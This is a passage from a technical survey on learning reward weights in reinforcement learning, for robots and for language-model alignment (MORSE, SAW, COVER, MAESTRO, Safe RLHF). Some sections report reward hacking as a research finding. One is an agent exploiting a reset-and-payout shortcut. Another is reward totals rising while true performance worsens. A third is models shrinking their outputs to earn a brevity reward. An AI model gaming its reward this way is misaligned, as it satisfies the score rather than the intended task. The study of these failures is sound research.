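| Random search | independent random draws | a score for each trained policy |
| Bayesian optimization | the most promising under a statistical model of earlier scores | scores that are similar for similar weights |
| Evolutionary search | variations on the best of a group | scores for the whole group |
| Search with early stopping | any of the above | early scores that predict final ones |
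| Population-based training | altered copies of the best weights, during training | scores during training, and a way to copy policies between runs |

In Bayesian optimization, a model predicts the score of untested weights and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A common rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction and tests the weights with the highest total. Suppose the model predicts 0.70 for one weight vector, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.60 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Adding two standard deviations gives 0.74 and 0.80, so the search next tries the second vector, whose score is less certain.

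*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied this approach to simulated robots. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, starting with random reward weights. $F$ was the distance travelled or the height reached. On the humanoid with SAC (soft actor-critic), searching the reward weights improved $F$ by 489% over tuning the learning algorithm's own settings. With PPO, the improvement was 64%. The gains were smaller on simpler robots.

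The search found these weights for the humanoid, with distance as $F$:

| Reward term | With SAC | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Control effort | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Impacts | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Staying alive | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The weight on speed is 2.7 times the weight on impacts with SAC, but less than a quarter of it with PPO. Either good weights depend on the learning algorithm, or many different weights work about equally well.

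A black-box search also needs an $F$ that distinguishes between imperfect policies. In a task where the humanoid had to stand up, few agents reached the full height of about 1.4 metres. A pass-or-fail score would have treated sitting up and kneeling as equal failures, so Faust and colleagues scored height instead.

*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) searched reward weights and learning settings together, because the best values of each depended on the other. Its evolutionary method trains many candidates for only a ninth of the full training time and continues with the promising ones. On a humanoid trained with SAC, the median score was 3,273 with default values, 5,284 after searching the weights alone and 6,033 after searching both. Random weights with an evolutionary search of the learning settings reached 5,913, so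 the evolutionary search of the weights added little here.

Early stopping has a risk similar to short-horizon bias, because it can discard weights whose benefits appear late in training. In some of the searches by Faust and colleagues, agents trained on the learned rewards performed best only near the end of training.

Language models can also propose candidates. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) gave a language-model agent the full history of scores and training curves and let it write new reward functions as code. On ten manipulation tasks, the agent's mean success rate was 29.9% higher than the average of five other language-model searches with the same number of evaluations. The agent can change the reward terms as well as their weights, so the result doesn't show how much improving the weights alone would help.

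The weighted return is a poor score here too. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent tuned the rewards of a four-legged robot over successive waves of training. Raising the weights on following the commanded speed increased the total reward to 174.1 but worsened the speed error to 0.282, compared with 0.263 for the best configuration.

### Evolving weights during training

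*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a way to search over settings without restarting training for every candidate. Several agents learn in parallel, and the weaker ones periodically copy the policies and settings of the stronger ones, then change the settings slightly. *DexPBT* (2023) applies this to robot arms and hands, with reward weights among the settings. The best agents continue unchanged, the middle 40% continue with altered settings, and altered copies of the best replace the worst. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a framework for training robots in simulation, includes an implementation.

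In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent had its own reward weights for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning maximized each agent's weighted reward, while the outer loop evolved the weights by selecting for winning matches.

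The weights changed as the agents improved. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. Towards the end of training, the agents defended their home base more often. On unfamiliar maps, a team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans.

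The best comparison agents with hand-tuned rewards plateaued at a lower skill level. But they trained by playing against themselves rather than in a population, so the learned weights may not explain the whole gap. Jaderberg and colleagues also list the outer search's greediness as a limitation. The search favours agents that are winning now and, like one-step methods, produces a schedule of weights.

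### Noisy scores and new shortcuts

Noise in training increases the risk of selecting weights because of a lucky score. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested this with rewards for four events in a grid world: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping it, and opening or closing something. Each event had a weight and two settings for how its reward wears off and recovers. Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the best ones. Each method tried 120 candidates, with three training runs on each of two tasks, and scored them by average success rate over training.

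The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 during the search, and the best random candidate scored 0.610. On fresh runs, the scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell by between 0.10 and 0.18, while those of all three random finalists rose. The selected CMA-ES reward then scored 0.596 and the random one 0.632. A final test with 20 new runs per task found no reliable advantage for the CMA-ES reward on the two tasks used in the search. The CMA-ES reward did better on a third, unseen task, although only 4 of the 20 agents trained with it solved that task. One search per method is not enough to rank the methods in general.

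Metoyer then gave new agents an action that reset the reward's internal state and collected a payout. The CMA-ES reward's average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The search had selected for good performance in an environment without this shortcut, so it did not favour rewards that would resist one.

### MAMO

In MAMO, which Filippini presented in 2026, a second reinforcement learning agent chooses the weight. The task is to run a software function on a small local server. More copies of the function, called replicas, cost more, but with too few the server rejects requests. A task agent sets the number of replicas $n$, up to 10, and receives the reward

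$$r = 1 - (1-w)\,c\,\frac{n}{10} - w\,p,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a replica and $p$ is the probability of rejection.

The weight agent picks $w$ in steps of 0.01, and the task agent trains with it for 15,000 iterations. The weight agent then observes the average cost and rejection rate over the last 300 steps and picks again. Its reward is zero if the average rejection rate exceeds 5%, and otherwise it receives a positive reward meant to favour low costs. Filippini describes this positive reward as equal to the execution cost. Taken literally, that would favour high costs, so the implementation presumably uses a measure that falls as cost rises.

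In the experiment, the workload rose and fell in a regular wave, like daily traffic, with random variation of up to 10%. The weight started at 0.99 and settled between 0.8 and 0.9. In an example with $w = 0.85$, the rejection rate stayed below 5%, and the agent used slightly more replicas than an exact solution computed with perfect knowledge of the workload.

This shows that the loop can work, but the test covers only one function and one learned weight. Filippini left comparisons with Bayesian optimization, multiplier-based schemes and other ways of choosing weights to future work. With only about 100 possible values of $w$, one could also try them all. The workload kept the same pattern throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weight would adapt to a lasting change in conditions, which is a main aim of the design.

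A Lagrange multiplier seems the most natural alternative, because the 5% limit on rejections is a constraint. Dividing the reward by $1-w$ shows that the penalty on rejections, relative to the cost of replicas, is $w/(1-w)$, so the learned weights correspond to multipliers between 4 and 9. A multiplier update would use the size of the violation directly, while MAMO's weight agent receives zero reward whether the server rejects 6% of requests or 60%. The agent observes the rejection rate but has to learn from experience how to respond.

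*Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares a similar design with other weights, though without cost budgets. A teacher agent adjusts three or four reward weights while a student agent learns to drive a robot. The teacher sees the recent weights and rewards, and is rewarded for the student's success at the main task. The table gives success rates in simulation, with standard deviations.

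| Weights | Narrow spaces | Off-road driving |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the teacher | 82.7 ± 2.0% | 76.7 ± 2.7% |
| Fixed by experts | 80.3 ± 2.0% | 34.4 ± 9.6% |
| Changed at random | 76.2 ± 2.7% | 12.2 ± 6.9% |

The gain over expert weights is small in narrow spaces and large off-road. Randomly changing the weights did worse than keeping them fixed in both tasks, so varying them isn't enough by itself. A comparison with fixed weights found by search would have been a harder test, since the experts' off-road weights may have been poor.

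### MORSE

A method can also use both gradients and black-box search. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents MORSE, which learns how to combine several simple rewards, such as one for speed and one for low effort. The designer supplies these rewards and a test of success. MORSE follows the hypergradient but jumps to new weights when progress stalls.

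The outer problem has poor local optima partly because success is rare. If the initial weights produce a policy that never succeeds, small changes to the weights usually produce another that never succeeds, so the gradient of the success rate carries almost no information. Conflicting rewards also contribute, since a policy can settle into behaviour that earns one reward but fails the task.

Xie and colleagues demonstrated this with a cart that had to balance a pole while moving right. One of the rewards penalized actions that helped stabilize the pole. Gradient updates alone reached a success rate of 30%. Adding periodic resets of the weights raised it to 50%, about the same as the best weights in a grid search. They also trained policies for about 100 random weight vectors on a simulated two-legged walker and found many separate peaks in performance. Some peaks could be artefacts, because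 training is noisy and the plot compresses three weights into two dimensions.

MORSE checks at regular intervals whether performance has improved enough. If it hasn't, MORSE jumps to new weights with probability $1 - P$, where $P$ is the current success rate. At a success rate of 20% it jumps four times out of five, and at 90% only one time in ten.

To choose where to jump, MORSE draws random candidates and favours those unlike the reward weights it has already tried. It measures novelty with two neural networks that take reward weights as input. One has fixed random parameters, and the other learns to predict the first network's output on past weights. The prediction error is usually low near those weights and higher elsewhere. After a jump, MORSE resets the policy so that behaviour learned under the old weights doesn't limit exploration, then resumes gradient updates.

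Xie and colleagues first tested the outer search on 30 artificial functions, without any reinforcement learning. The table gives the average final value, where 1 is the maximum.

| Search method | Average | On functions with sparse, sharp peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.659 | 0.200 |
| Gradient with jumps at fixed intervals | 0.496 | 0.102 |
| MORSE with random candidates | 0.840 | 0.701 |
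| MORSE with CMA | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| MORSE with novelty | 0.873 | 0.873 |

Jumping at fixed intervals did worse than not jumping because it abandoned good solutions. Making jumps depend on performance produced most of the gain, and choosing novel candidates added only a little on average. On smooth functions, random candidates did better than novel ones (0.872 against 0.799).

The main experiments cover eight simulated robot tasks with two to nine rewards each. MORSE outperformed the gradient-only method on all of them and performed about as well as hand-tuned weights. When Xie and colleagues widened the range of allowed weights from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] on three tasks, the gradient-only method performed much worse, but MORSE stayed stable.

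However, Xie and colleagues based the success tests on the behaviour of policies trained with the hand-tuned weights. On the three tasks with a wider range, they set the thresholds so that those policies succeeded more than 90% of the time. The experiments therefore show that MORSE can match a known good solution, but leave little room for it to find a better one.

MORSE has no cost budgets in its inner problem. Limits on effort or torque are part of the success test, so a policy that exceeds them fails the test, but nothing enforces them during training. If MORSE jumps to new weights too often, it discards good ones before the policy has adapted to them, and if it jumps too rarely, it explores too few.

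### Weights that change with the state

A fixed weight vector applies the same trade-off in every state, but a robot might do better by favouring speed in open space and caution near obstacles. To allow this, the outer level learns a function $w(s)$ from states to weights. A fixed vector is the special case where $w$ is constant, so the best state-dependent weights are at least as good as the best fixed ones, though they may be harder to learn.

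MORSE and BiPaRS put such a function, $w(s)$, into the training reward, so the policy can plan for changes in the weights. This can have side effects. For example, if speed earns more in open space, the robot may take detours to stay there. The alternative is to train a lower-level policy that accepts any weights as input and let a higher-level policy choose them as the situation changes. The lower-level policy then acts as though the current weights will last, and the higher-level policy accounts for later changes.

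Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, took the second approach in a grid world where an agent collects fruit, recharges and avoids danger. They trained the lower-level policy, froze it, and then trained the higher-level policy to keep the agent alive as long as possible. The higher-level policy learned to change priorities with the situation and outperformed the fixed and hand-written weights they tested. They also proved a bound on how far the result can fall short of the best unrestricted policy. The bound depends on how closely the frozen policy, under some choice of weights, can imitate the unrestricted one, and is zero if the imitation is exact.

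Cost limits make switching between reward weights harder, because switching can be unsafe even when each set of weights is safe on its own. A policy trained with fixed weights may meet its cost limit only because it rarely enters dangerous states. For example, a cautious policy always approaches obstacles slowly. If the robot speeds through open space under other weights and switches to the cautious policy just before an obstacle, that policy has to act at a speed it has hardly ever encountered.

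Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy*, a workshop paper, therefore apply the limit to the higher-level policy. Every five steps, this policy draws a weight vector $z$ at random, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,z) - \lambda\, C(s,z)}{\alpha}\right).$$

$R$ is the predicted task return, $C$ the predicted cost, $\lambda$ a Lagrange multiplier and $\alpha$ the strength of an entropy bonus. In open space, most weights have similar predicted values, so many of them remain likely. Near an obstacle, some weights lead to many more collisions and become unlikely. With $\alpha = 2$, a weight vector whose penalized value is 1 lower than another's is 61% as likely to be chosen, and one whose value is 10 lower is less than 1% as likely.

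The lower-level policy first learns to follow random weights. Both levels then train together without the cost limit. Finally, the lower level is frozen while the higher level learns to meet the limit.

In the test, a simulated point moved back and forth along a corridor with slowly moving obstacles in the middle. The limit was two collisions per 1,000-step episode. Over three runs, collisions often exceeded the limit until the final stage, when the average fell below it and stayed there. The task return also fell. The higher-level policy put more weight on avoiding collisions when the point was near obstacles, and reduced that weight after the point passed them.

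The experiment didn't compare switching with fixed weights, so it doesn't show whether switching improves the trade-off between return and collisions. Al Ozaibi and colleagues observed that the higher-level policy partly acted as a corrective controller. If that policy has to keep adjusting the weights to prevent collisions, the weights are more like steering commands than measures of how much each goal matters.

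## Learned weights in language model training

When a language model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. One score for the finished response is rarely enough. A maths answer should be correct, short and easy to follow. A call to a software tool needs the right content in the right format. A chat assistant should be helpful without being harmful, and these goals often conflict. Developers therefore compute several rewards for each response, using fixed rules, a second language model as a judge, or reward models trained on human preferences. They usually train on a weighted sum of these rewards.

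Many of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

Fixed weights can fail when one reward is easier to earn than another. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short programs, with equal weights on passing tests and brevity. The programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, and the pass rate fell from 56.5% to 42.4%.

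### A one-step rule for the weights

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) states the choice of weights as a two-level problem without cost limits:

$$\max_w \sum_i J_i\big(\pi^*(w)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi^*(w) \in \arg\max_\pi \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi).$$

The outer objective is the plain sum of the returns, so learned weights can beat equal ones only by making up for imperfect training.

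The method looks one update ahead, as other meta-gradient methods do. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the sum of the returns by about

$$\eta \sum_i w_i I_i, \qquad I_i = \nabla J_i^\top \sum_k \nabla J_k.$$

This gain is linear in the weights, so maximizing it directly would put all the weight on the reward with the largest $I_i$. To prevent that, the method adds a penalty of strength $\mu$ for moving away from the previous weights, which leads to the update

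$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}.$$

Suppose the gradients for accuracy, clarity and conciseness are $(2,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their sum is $(3,1)$, so the values of $I_i$ are 6, 3 and 1. With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, equal weights change to 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. Accuracy gains weight because its gradient is large and because learning it also improves clarity. The rule also depends on the units of each reward. Doubling the conciseness reward would raise its $I_i$ from 1 to 4, although the task is the same.

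If one reward kept the largest $I_i$ and the step size stayed constant, its weight would approach 1. The method uses a shrinking step size, and if the step sizes have a finite sum, the ratio between any two weights stays bounded.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems. Responses were scored for accuracy by exact match with the known answer, for conciseness by comparing their length with the average of earlier responses, and for clarity by checking for words such as "first" and "second". During training, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept rising, which fits the finding that the model learned to be brief sooner than to be clear.

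The derivation assumes that the total gradient is a weighted sum of the separate gradients. Clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model, breaks this assumption, so these experiments effectively turned clipping off. The study also includes runs with ordinary clipping and a constant learning rate. The table gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the Pareto front of each run. The fixed weights are 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 each for response length and clarity.

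| Algorithm | Fixed weights, same comparison | Learned weights | Fixed weights, ordinary settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 0.755 / 1,361 / 0.825 | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 |
| RLOO | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 |

In the direct comparison, learned weights shortened responses with all three algorithms and improved accuracy with REINFORCE. But with ordinary settings, fixed weights did about as well under GRPO and produced much shorter responses under the other two algorithms. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from the changed settings making the fixed-weight baselines perform worse.

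Training with the learned weights reached its Pareto fronts about 6 steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70. Each step takes longer, however, because the method computes a separate gradient for every reward, though only for the model's middle layers. The gains were also limited for Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy fell whenever their responses became shorter.

### The hypervolume variant

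A second method in the same study keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a common factor:

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV).$$

Here $\Delta HV$ is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model adds to the Pareto front found so far. The factor is 0.5 if the front hasn't grown and approaches 2 if it has grown a lot. It makes updates larger when the front has grown but leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged.

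Under GRPO, this factor should have almost no effect, because it is the same for every response in a group and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Yet the reported GRPO results differ from the baseline. With half the weight on accuracy, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. With the weights in the table above, accuracy rose from 0.837 to 0.840, but length also rose, from 650 to 731. If the code follows the standard formula, these differences are mostly noise between runs, and they are about as large as many of the gains in this literature.

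### Weights for each prompt

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, use a small network to choose weights for each prompt. The language model receives these weights $w$ as an extra input, writes responses, and learns to imitate the 70% that score highest. The small network then minimizes

$$-\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x, w) + 0.5\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat w \,\|\, w), \qquad \hat w_i \propto e^{r_i/0.5},$$

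where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response that passed the selection and $r_i$ are its rewards. The KL divergence measures how far the network's weights are from the target $\hat w$.

The first term is low when the weights make the selected response likely, so it favours weights that the language model already follows easily. The second term gives more weight to rewards that are already high. If a response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, the target puts 73% of the weight on helpfulness. Max-min weighting would instead favour harmlessness, because it has the lower score. Neither term measures whether the weights lead to a better model.

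This design teaches the model what the weights mean by pairing each response with weights that describe it. For example, a response that turned out more helpful than harmless is paired with weights that favour helpfulness. The weights are labels for responses, not judgements of what matters. In the final tests, Xu and colleagues set the weights by hand and checked whether the responses matched them.

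Xu and colleagues' method mostly produced better trade-offs than the alternatives on summarization with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and chat with a 4-billion-parameter model. On one pair of summary rewards, it only matched Reward Soups, which trains a separate model for each reward and averages their parameters. When they replaced the learned weights with the target $\hat w$ itself, the results were worse than with random weights. Changing the strength of the second term made little difference.

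### Weights from the spread of each reward

Other rules adapt the weights without an outer objective. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sets each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation in the current batch divided by its mean. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate $p$, this equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The coefficient is therefore 0.33 for a reward that the model earns 90% of the time and 3 for one that it earns 10% of the time, which gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

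SAW is meant to keep noise in a reward the model has already mastered from hiding progress on another. Suppose four responses score 0.92, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.95 on the mastered reward, with the differences due to noise. On the new reward, the first response scores 0.04 and the others score 0. With equal weights, the totals are 0.96, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.95. The first response equals the group average and gets no credit, while the second gets the most. SAW puts about 99% of the weight on the new reward, which gives the first response clearly the highest total.

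The rule does not account for whether a rare reward is worth pursuing. The coefficient also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, so He and colleagues shift rewards that can be negative. A designer can still set priorities by multiplying SAW's weights by fixed ones.

He et al. compared SAW directly with the gradient-based rule from 2025. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools, with separate rewards for format and correctness. GDPO is a version of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately before adding them. The table gives overall accuracy in percent on a public test of tool use.

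| Model and algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient-based weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |

SAW comes first in every row, but three of its four leads over the gradient-based rule are below 0.2 percentage points. The gradient-based rule won in some categories, scoring 4.88% against 4.12% on multi-turn conversations with the 3B model and GDPO, for example. He et al. averaged four evaluations but give no spread across training runs, so the ranking by accuracy is uncertain. A summarization test gave a similar result under GRPO, where SAW scored 18.80 out of 20 in total and the gradient-based rule scored 18.76.

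The difference in speed is much clearer. On the 3B model, a GRPO step took 119 seconds with equal weights, 122 with SAW and 344 with gradient-based weights. Both tasks had only two rewards, and the gradient-based rule needs an extra pass through the model for each additional reward.

### Weights from covariance

Lu and Jiang, who both worked on the gradient-based rule, later looked for the reason why some rewards get worse during training. They consider a small update that makes each response more likely in proportion to $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is its weighted score. The average of reward $m$ then changes by approximately

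$$\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \eta \sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

A reward improves if the responses that earn it also tend to have a high weighted total. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, half are short, and no short answer is correct. The variance of the accuracy reward is 0.09, and its covariance with the brevity reward is −0.05. With weight $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on brevity, the covariance of accuracy with the weighted total is $0.09w - 0.05(1-w)$. Accuracy therefore improves if $w$ is above about 0.36 and gets worse if it is below.

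Their method, COVER, tracks a running average $\bar c_m$ of a similar covariance and raises a reward's weight when this average falls below a target $c_m^*$:

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\, e^{\eta_w \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m)}.$$

This resembles the update for a Lagrange multiplier, but the target is for how strongly training favours a reward, not how much of that reward the model receives. Unlike a multiplier, the unscaled weight never decreases.

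On maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, equal weights ended at an accuracy of 0.358, down 0.149 from the peak. COVER with a target of 0.40 ended at 0.435, down 0.101, with somewhat less concise answers. Training on accuracy alone reached 0.535. The covariance normally lies between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached 0.40, and COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, to 74% of the total. A simple schedule that steadily increases the weight might have done as well. With a target of 0.15, which is inside the normal range, COVER did no better than equal weights.

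The covariance also doesn't explain some declines. When the model learned to summarize news articles, its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and their coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Yet the covariance for coverage was rarely negative, and COVER didn't prevent these declines.

Lu and Jiang tested eight other ways of adapting weights or gradients alongside equal weights. On two Qwen2.5 models, every method that learned the task, including the gradient-based rule, fell at least 0.10 below its peak accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy fell this way only with equal weights. The model therefore mattered at least as much as the weighting rule.

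### Training on one reward at a time

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, object to weighted sums altogether. Averaging several rewards brings the scores of different responses closer together, which they argue weakens the learning signal. If $M$ rewards each have variance $\sigma^2$, the correlation between any two is at most $\rho$, and the weights $w_m$ add up to one, the variance of the weighted sum is at most

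$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m^2\Big).$$

With five equal weights and a correlation of 0.44, the weighted sum has 55% of the original variance. Measurements on answers to medical questions showed a similar drop, with a variance of 0.10 for the weighted sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for the five separate categories, such as accuracy and completeness.

Lower variance alone shouldn't matter under GRPO, which Lan and colleagues use, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the spread. The four responses in the SAW example show a more serious problem, in which noise in one reward cancels the signal in another and rescaling the total cannot recover that signal.

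Their alternative trains on one category at a time, which amounts to putting all the weight on a different reward at each stage. With the same number of updates and five random seeds, it beat the weighted sum at four model sizes. The score rose from 0.556 to 0.576 for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) and from 0.762 to 0.788 for the largest (14 billion). The order of the categories affected the result, so Lan and colleagues added an outer loop that searches this very restricted set of weights, picking the next category according to task performance.

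### One model for many weights

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) lets the user choose the weights. Its method, MAESTRO, trains one model to follow any weights given in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". When a user asked the trained model which animals to hunt for fun, it gave a list when helpfulness had all the weight, added advice about licences and local laws when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when harmlessness had all the weight.

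During training, the method has to decide which weights to practise. MAESTRO draws them from a probability distribution and lets an adversary adjust that distribution towards weights for which the current model scores badly:

$$\max_\theta\; \min_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\alpha}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The parameters $\alpha$ determine whether the draws cluster near the middle, near the extremes or around one goal. When MAESTRO updates $\alpha$, it replaces each reward with roughly its rank within the batch, so that a reward on a large scale doesn't dominate the adversary's choice. The model still trains on the ordinary weighted rewards.

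Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with MAESTRO in 8.95 GPU hours for harmlessness and helpfulness. Training a separate model for each of 11 weight vectors took 101.94 hours, and every other method took at least 18.53. MAESTRO also had the highest hypervolume on all three reward pairs for which they report it. The adversary improved on three fixed distributions only slightly for harmlessness and helpfulness, but much more for humour and helpfulness. The fixed distribution that worked best on the first pair was the worst on the second.

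### Enforcing a limit on harm

The methods above balance rewards without enforcing a cost limit, so a model can become more harmful whenever the gain in helpfulness outweighs the added harm. Even MAESTRO's instruction to be 100% harmless sets no maximum rate of harmful responses. Constrained alignment treats harm as a cost with a limit and learns a Lagrange multiplier for that limit.

*BeaverTails* (2023) and *Safe RLHF* (2023) established this approach. *Safe RLHF* trains a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harmfulness, then trains the language model to maximize $r - \lambda c$ while adjusting $\lambda$ according to the measured cost. When *BeaverTails* trained Alpaca-7B with a multiplier, the model's responses had lower costs and higher rewards, as measured by the cost and reward models.

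*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a different use of multipliers by Moskovitz and colleagues in 2023. A reward model approximates what people want, and beyond some point, raising its score further makes the responses worse. Their method keeps the language model close to its original behaviour while multipliers bring each reward to a target. These multipliers act as learned reward weights, but someone has to find the targets first, for instance by training models past the point where responses get worse and scoring them with a more trusted reward model.

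Most constrained methods also penalize the distance from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a coefficient $\beta$. Like an entropy bonus, this penalty leaves a single best policy for each multiplier:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}.$$

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this formula to reduce the problem to a search for one number, $\lambda$, and applies the result when the model generates responses. Suppose the original model gives a risky but helpful answer half the time, with a reward and cost of 1, and otherwise refuses, with a reward and cost of 0. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$, the best policy gives the risky answer 88% of the time. Limiting risky answers to 20% requires $\lambda = 1.69$.

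Finding the right multiplier for a large model is harder, and later work questions how reliably training does so. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and replaces the limit with one that must hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that multiplier methods guarantee feasibility only on average over training, and nobody can average the parameters of a large model. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only above the budget $b$:

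$$J(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; C(\pi) - b\big).$$

In the example, any fixed $\lambda$ above 1.69 keeps the risky answer at exactly 20%, so the designer needs only a large enough value. The limit still applies to the average cost, so individual responses can be very harmful.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps a learned multiplier in an experiment on a small 70-million-parameter model. With a cap of 1 in the example, the method couldn't enforce the budget, and the model would give the risky answer half the time. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that multiplier-based methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints poorly, and develops an alternative that maximizes one objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extend constrained alignment to multimodal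 models.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) has the formulation closest to a constrained multi-objective problem. It gives soft objectives fixed weights and hard objectives learned multipliers, and its convergence result applies to the final model rather than an average over training. The designer still chooses the weights on the soft objectives, though an outer loop could learn them. *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies bilevel learning with several outer objectives to language models, but uses it to weight the training data rather than the rewards.

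## Whether the weights can be identified

Quite different rules for weighting a language model's rewards can lead to nearly the same score, so a learned weight vector may be one of many that would have worked. The weights can be identified from behaviour if only one weight vector could have produced the trained policy, and from the outer objective $F$ if one weight vector scores higher on it than all others.

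The answers can differ. If $F$ counts falls, two gaits that never cause a fall get the same score, even if they come from different weights and are visibly different. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, C has the highest minimum return, but any first weight between 0.25 and 0.6 produces C. If $F$ depends on the weights only through the policy, weights that produce the same policy get the same value of $F$, so $F$ can't distinguish between them.

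### Sources of ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, usually on the assumption that the expert acts optimally. Researchers have found several reasons why different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

| Source | Example | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Common scale, without an entropy bonus | weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (6, 4) | the size of the weights |
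| Redundant rewards | two smoothness rewards that are always equal | how the weight divides between them |
| Potential shaping | a reward for progress towards a goal | the weight on progress |
| Ties between policies | the monitoring agent with every region worth 1 | whether these weights apply, since they fit any behaviour |
| Active constraints | a gait that exactly meets its energy limit | how strongly the reward pushes against the limit |

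Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward without changing the ranking of policies. A reward for progress has this form if $\Phi$ is the negative distance to the goal, so weights of 0 and 10 on it give the same best policy.

Without an entropy bonus, behaviour usually narrows the weights to a range, as with policy C. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) maps such ranges for small grid layouts. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of possible weights, while others left a much larger region, typically because their best routes had similar features.

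An entropy bonus removes the ties. It also lets an observer who knows the bonus coefficient $\beta$ infer the scale of the weights from how random the behaviour is. Doubling every weight makes the agent less random and has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$.

### What a policy reveals about its reward

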